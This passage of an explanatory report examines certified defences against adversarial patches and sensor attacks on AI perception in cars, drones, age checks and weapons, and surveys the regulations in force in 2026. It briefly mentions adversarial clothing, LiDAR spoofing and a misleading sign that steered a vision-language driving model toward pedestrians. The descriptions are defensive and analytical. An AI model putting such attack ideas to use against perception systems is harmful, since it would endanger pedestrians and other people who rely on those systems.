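PatchCURE combines the two. Its first layers process small regions and run once per image. The program then masks parts of their output and runs only the remaining layers repeatedly. Designers can choose where to split the network, and an earlier split gives more accuracy and more certificates but less speed. The fastest version runs about as fast as an undefended model. Against one patch covering 2% of the image, it certified over 18 percentage points more images than earlier fast defences. These gains may not carry over to detectors, because finding every pedestrian in a street is harder than classifying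 a photograph.

Researchers have continued to extend patch certificates. *CertMask* (2025) chooses its masks so that the computation needed for certification grows only linearly, but leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) guarantees an alarm for harmful patched versions of some images that earlier methods could not certify, including images the model gets wrong even without a patch.

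### LiDAR, combined sensors and written answers

A certificate for a camera doesn't cover an attacker who deletes a pedestrian from the LiDAR data. *MMCert* is a provable defence for models that combine several kinds of input, and it covers attacks on more than one of them. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing to attacks that mix different kinds of change. For a car, such a proof would need a realistic limit on how much an attacker can change each sensor's data. The LiDAR limit would have to allow for the laser attack described earlier, which removed every point on a pedestrian.

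*Hi-ALPS* (2025) tests LiDAR detectors by experiment instead of proof. It subjected six detectors to increasingly severe changes in their input, because a single successful attack doesn't show whether the detector was weak or the attack unusually strong. A detector that withstands every level has passed a hard test, but it could still fail against an attack the test didn't include.

Vision-language models raise a different problem for smoothing, because two noisy copies of an image rarely produce the same sentence, which leaves few identical answers to count. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by using another classifier to sort the answers into groups, such as harmful and harmless, and counting the answers in each group. They also show that smoothing can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual with little loss, which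 matters because a large model has to write an answer for each sample.

The proof then holds only if the sorting classifier's error rate has a known limit. If the classifier might missort up to 5% of answers, an observed majority of 90% guarantees a true majority of only 85%, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.52 when σ = 0.5. The radius is also too small to cover most attacks that use words in a scene, since a legible sign changes many pixels by a large amount.

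### A certificate can protect a wrong answer

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer with a probability of 0.75. If that answer is "no person", smoothing with σ = 0.5 gives every photograph of a pedestrian a certificate with a radius of 0.34. An image that an attacker has altered can also receive a certificate, which guarantees that small changes won't restore the right answer.

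Published rates avoid this problem because researchers know the right labels for their test images and count only correct answers. A car on the road has no such labels. ObjectSeeker's certification procedure requires the pedestrian's true location, so the car can run the defence but can't check whether the person ahead is among the certified 10%. *MRCert* (2026) addresses part of this problem, namely how to certify images that may already contain a patch when a deployed system receives them.

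Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may make systems less secure. A company that believes its model is guaranteed to resist attacks may neglect other protections, and an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for adversarial examples. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also point out that the usual limits don't cover simple changes such as rotating an image.

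*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates that assume a limit on the total size of a change. It treats resistance to such changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and argues that proofs can end the cycle in which each new defence falls to a new attack. Both positions are reasonable if the requirement is treated as only a minimum. Failure within a tiny radius is a real defect, but a model that meets the requirement may still miss a pedestrian in a patterned shirt. A manufacturer that offers a certificate as evidence of safety should therefore state the assumed attacker alongside the percentage.

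A system can make a bad decision even when its perception is correct and certified. DriveLM had identified the pedestrians on the crossing when a misleading sign made it turn towards them, so a proof that an attacker could not hide them from it would not have helped. Such a proof would not have helped in Tempe either, where Uber's software detected the woman but kept changing her label. DetectorGuard's standard requires only a box over some part of the person, whatever the label.

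## What must a manufacturer or operator show before such a system is used?

A manufacturer can get official approval for a car without proving anything about how it would respond to a pedestrian in a patterned shirt. Approval is an authority's decision that a product, or the company behind it, meets the rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the main international rule on vehicle security, requires manufacturers to hold a "Certificate of Compliance". This certificate confirms that the company has procedures for managing attacks, and it lasts at most three years. It differs from the mathematical certificate described in the previous section, which is a proof about one image and one limit on the attacker.

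A mathematical proof can still be part of the evidence that helps a manufacturer get approval. ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers about 10% of road users with a patch on them, which would show an authority a low but guaranteed minimum level of protection.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under new UN rules on automated driving, it consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, according to a law firm's summary of the draft, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The argument has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. For example, 300 track tests in which a car stopped for a dummy support a claim about city streets only if the track resembled those streets.

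No evidence could show that a vehicle detects pedestrians despite every kind of deliberate interference, because anyone can blind a car by covering its sensors. A manufacturer could instead claim that, at up to 30 mph on dry roads, its vehicle detects any pedestrian in its path from at least 26 metres away, even if someone has altered clothing or signs nearby or interfered with one sensor. It would then have to support several smaller claims.

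| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The list of attacks covers what people could realistically do | Risk assessment, published research, outside testers | Nobody can list attacks that don't exist yet |
| The vehicle detects adults and children under those attacks | Track tests with dummies, certified detection rates | Tests cover few patterns, distances and light levels |
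| It brakes in time when one sensor misses someone | Closed-loop tests | Simulated errors may not resemble real ones |
| Its defences don't cause dangerous false alarms | Records of ordinary driving | Rare errors take a lot of driving to find |
| The company will notice new attacks | Vehicle logs, incident reports | A successful attack may leave no sign in the log |

The first claim is the hardest to support with evidence, and more testing doesn't solve the problem. If a car passes *n* independent trials without a miss, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate under the same conditions is below about 3/*n*. For 300 trials with one patterned coat, that limit is 1%. But the limit doesn't apply to other coats, and an attacker won't choose a coat at random. Most of the attacks on commercial cars' sign recognition failed, but the two that worked did so on every run. An average success rate would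 therefore badly understate the risk from someone who knew which attack to use.

The last claim is difficult to show for a different reason. If an attack hides a pedestrian completely, the car's list of detected objects won't include them. Unless the company keeps the raw images and checks them, an attack that doesn't cause a crash will look like an uneventful drive.

### Which rules apply in December 2026?

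| Rule or test | Status | Does it mention attacks on perception? | Pass mark | Test required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 (vehicle security) | In force | Interference with sensors, but not adversarial examples | None in the text; authorities set their own | Yes, method left open |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Not yet in force | Summaries mention only cybersecurity in general | As safe as a competent, careful driver | Yes, method left open |
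| ISO 21448 (vehicle safety) | Voluntary | Excludes security threats | Developer sets targets | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in vehicles) | Voluntary | Not its main subject | No general figure | Yes, as part of the safety argument |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes, adversarial examples | None | Yes, under Article 9 |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Not binding | Security threats specific to machine learning | No general figure | Yes |
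| ISO/IEC 27566-1 (age checks) | Voluntary | Security in general | None | No set method |
| NIST's age evaluation | Voluntary | No | None | It is itself a test |
| Article 36 (new weapons) | In force for treaty members | No | Whether the law prohibits the weapon's use | No, only a legal review |

### Vehicle security under Regulation 155

Regulation 155 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some other vehicles in countries that have adopted it. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority, says in its guidance *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements closely match those of ISO 21434, an engineering standard for vehicle security.

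The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test whether the protection works. The authority then tests a vehicle to confirm that the documented measures are present, but it checks only a sample of them and concentrates on risks rated as high. If a manufacturer rates attacks on perception as a low risk, the authority may therefore never test the vehicle's defenses against them.

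An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider. Most involve hacking, such as false software updates or stolen passwords. Two are closer to the attacks in earlier sections: interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The example of manipulation is a magnet used to tamper with a gearbox sensor.

The annex's remedies for these two threats don't suit attacks on perception. For interference, it prescribes security controls on systems with remote access, and for manipulation, measures against unauthorised access. Neither would stop an attack using a patterned shirt, because the wearer doesn't access the system. The manufacturer must then find another suitable remedy. Elsewhere the annex suggests comparing data from different sources, which would be more useful, but it lists this as a remedy for threats such as falsified mileage.

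It seems better to read the regulation broadly, so that a shirt can count as a cyber threat. The regulation defines a threat as any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person, and it requires the assessment to cover "any other relevant risk". The pedestrian is also in the same danger whether the attacker changes the car's software or what its camera records. A manufacturer might still argue that a shirt isn't a cyber threat, because the regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". An explicit entry in the annex would settle the matter.

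Each national authority sets its own minimum performance levels. It must describe these levels in a shared database at least 14 days before its first approval under them, so that other authorities can comment. Participating countries recognise one another's approvals, so a lenient authority could let a weak design onto roads abroad.

The regulation's strongest feature for this subject is that, after approval, the manufacturer must report on new attacks at least once a year and confirm that its protections still work. Many defences fail once attackers adapt to them, so a test before the first sale would soon be out of date.

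### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for the first worldwide rules on fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules come in two texts with much the same technical content. One will bind countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. The other is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. After the vote, each country in that group is expected to start bringing some or all of the template into national law, or explain why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

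The binding regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries on 30 July that they had six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. In June, UN News (2026) had expected it to take effect in about a month.

Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They will need a safety case, a company-wide system for managing safety, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Authorities will check whether the manufacturer's test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Researchers have published designs for adversarial shirts since 2019, so a manufacturer could hardly call them unforeseeable, but an authority might still accept that they are too rare to need testing.

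It is unclear how the comparison with a human driver applies to attacks. An adversarial shirt doesn't fool a careful driver, so a strict reading would require the car to detect everyone in such clothing whom a careful driver would see. A manufacturer could instead compare overall crash rates, which rare attacks would barely change. A proposed amendment to the draft guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose and explain their own approach, with no single approach presumed better. Countries won't vote on the guidance until March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

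The European Union has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which it extended in 2026 to cover automated parking. The original 2022 version suggests a maximum of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or roughly eight years for 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day. Even that record would be weak evidence of safety under attack if nobody had attacked the cars during those years.

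### A gap between safety and security

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the main standard for vehicles that cause danger even though nothing in them has broken, as when a camera misses a pedestrian because of low sun. It requires developers to look for such situations, set targets for acceptable risk and show that the vehicle meets them. But it does not cover cybersecurity threats.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar thinking to AI components. It covers their whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring on the road, and calls for an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

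Safety and security engineers may each leave adversarial clothing to the other. A safety engineer may treat it as a security problem because someone is deceiving the car on purpose, while a security engineer may treat it as a perception problem because nobody has broken into the car's systems. The wearer's intention could decide which standard applies. If shops sold a shirt whose pattern happened to defeat detectors, ISO 21448 would cover the resulting danger, but the same shirt worn by an attacker would be a security matter. A manufacturer can avoid this gap by putting safety and security evidence into one safety case.

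### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is clearer about attacks on perception than any of the vehicle rules. Under *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, "high-risk" AI systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples, which the article defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

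The article requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no minimum. It also directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulty of putting such requirements into practice. Other articles make these requirements more concrete. Under Article 9, a provider must test its system against measures and thresholds it has fixed beforehand, so it can't lower the thresholds after a bad result. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and security that the tests covered.

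None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as many in policing and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

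Systems already on sale before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers a whole model, so a company that sells one copy of a scan reader to a private clinic in July 2028 could keep selling identical copies for years. It also gives companies a reason to avoid fixing a weakness that needs a major redesign, because the redesign would end the exemption.

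The article has little direct effect on vehicles, because cars and drones belong to a group of products that are exempt from most of the Act, including Article 15. When the Commission writes new approval rules for these products, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, so those rules could cover adversarial examples. In July 2026, lawmakers moved machinery, which includes many robots, into the same group. They told the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

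Article 15 applies directly to medical devices, but the Commission may limit it where medical law already gives equal protection. The Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Aircraft and drones

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has described the evidence it wants for machine learning more fully than most regulators. Its 2024 guidance is based on "learning assurance", a documented process to show that the training data represent real operating conditions and that the model works on new data. Developers also have to test the model's stability and identify security threats that machine learning introduces. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this work.

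The guidance covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more independent systems for later. It would probably exclude a drone like the one in the CHAI study, which had to choose a roof for an emergency landing by itself. Many small drones also need no individual approval to fly in the EU, as long as they stay within limits on weight, height and distance from people. A hobbyist's drone may therefore never undergo EASA's assessment.

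Since July 2026, EU law has required the Commission to consider the AI Act's high-risk requirements when it makes several more kinds of aviation rule. One of those requirements is that systems resist adversarial examples, but the Commission still has to decide how aviation rules should reflect it.

### Age checks

ISO/IEC 27566-1, the international standard for age checks, appeared in December 2025. It defines common terms and the characteristics a system should have, including performance, privacy and security, but sets no limit on how many children may get past. Two further parts, on technical methods and on comparing systems, are unfinished. A standard test with makeup and false beards would fit well in the part on comparison.

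The best public comparison of age-estimation software comes from NIST, the US standards institute. Companies submit their software voluntarily, and NIST runs it on millions of government photographs, such as visa and border pictures. Its first report, in 2024, covered six products and found that the best software's average error on visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1. NIST also reports how often software estimates that a child is older than a chosen age, and breaks down its results by sex and region of birth, but it does not approve products.

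A good result in this evaluation is weak evidence that a product can handle disguises, because few people try to look older in a visa photograph. Drawn-on stubble sharply reduced MiVOLO's ability to recognise children, and NIST could test commercial products for the same weakness by adding disguised faces to the evaluation.

In the UK, age checks for pornography must be "highly effective". Ofcom, the regulator, judges this by accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness, but sets no numerical minimum for any of them. It expects services to guard against evasion methods that children can easily use, which should include drawing on a moustache if that fools the check. A service could comply without publishing how many disguised children pass its check.

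### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out the review itself and need not publish it. No international body checks the result, and the article does not prescribe any tests.

Lawyers can hardly answer the question for an AI-controlled weapon without technical evidence. The sentry guns in Kwik's story could tell rifles from ordinary objects until an enemy handed out toy turtles that the guns mistook for rifles. The guns might pass a review that considered only their accuracy on unaltered scenes. Reviews normally consider how a state expects to use a weapon, and any army should expect its enemy to attempt deception. A sound review would therefore include tests by people trying to make the weapon mistake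 civilians for fighters.

The review would also need to cover false signs of protection, although that raises the separate question of perfidy. Software updates make review harder, because a retrained model may have weaknesses that the reviewed version did not. An army that updates its models every month would need a way to decide which changes require a new review.

The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons goes further than Article 36 by requiring tests in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries". The directive sets no maximum failure rate for these tests, and outsiders rarely learn the results.

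### Should the rules set a fixed pass mark?

The best argument for a fixed pass mark is that developers otherwise choose the tests they have to pass. Ad-YOLO, for instance, did far better in its designers' own tests than in an outside team's. A common test would let buyers compare products and make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient authority. It would also show the public how much risk a regulator had accepted, which words like "appropriate" leave open.

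Ad-YOLO also illustrates a risk of fixed tests. A company that knows the official test could likewise train its model on the kind of attack the test uses, and passing would then show only that the model was prepared for older attacks.

Suitable limits depend on the setting, since a car has to detect people from farther away on a wet road than on a dry one. A high pass mark for detection could lead manufacturers to accept more false alarms, and so more needless braking.

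GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the UN negotiators' co-chair said the driving rules rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. US vehicle administrators told the US government that they also prefer performance requirements to prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026). China plans national rules with more detailed provisions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules but warned against treating them as "definitive validation" of the technology.

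A regulator could standardise the testing procedure without setting the same pass mark for every use. It could require independent testers to design new attacks with full knowledge of the defences, repeat the tests after major updates, and publish separate results for children and adults. The manufacturer would then have to explain in its safety case why those results are acceptable for the speeds and places in which the vehicle will operate.

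A numerical limit would suit age checks best, because the task is nearly the same on every website and a laboratory can test thousands of faces cheaply. A regulator could cap both the share of disguised 12-year-olds that a check for adults admits and the share of adults it turns away, so that no company could pass by rejecting everyone. A published pass mark would be much less useful for weapons, because an enemy would learn from it how much deception the weapon can withstand.
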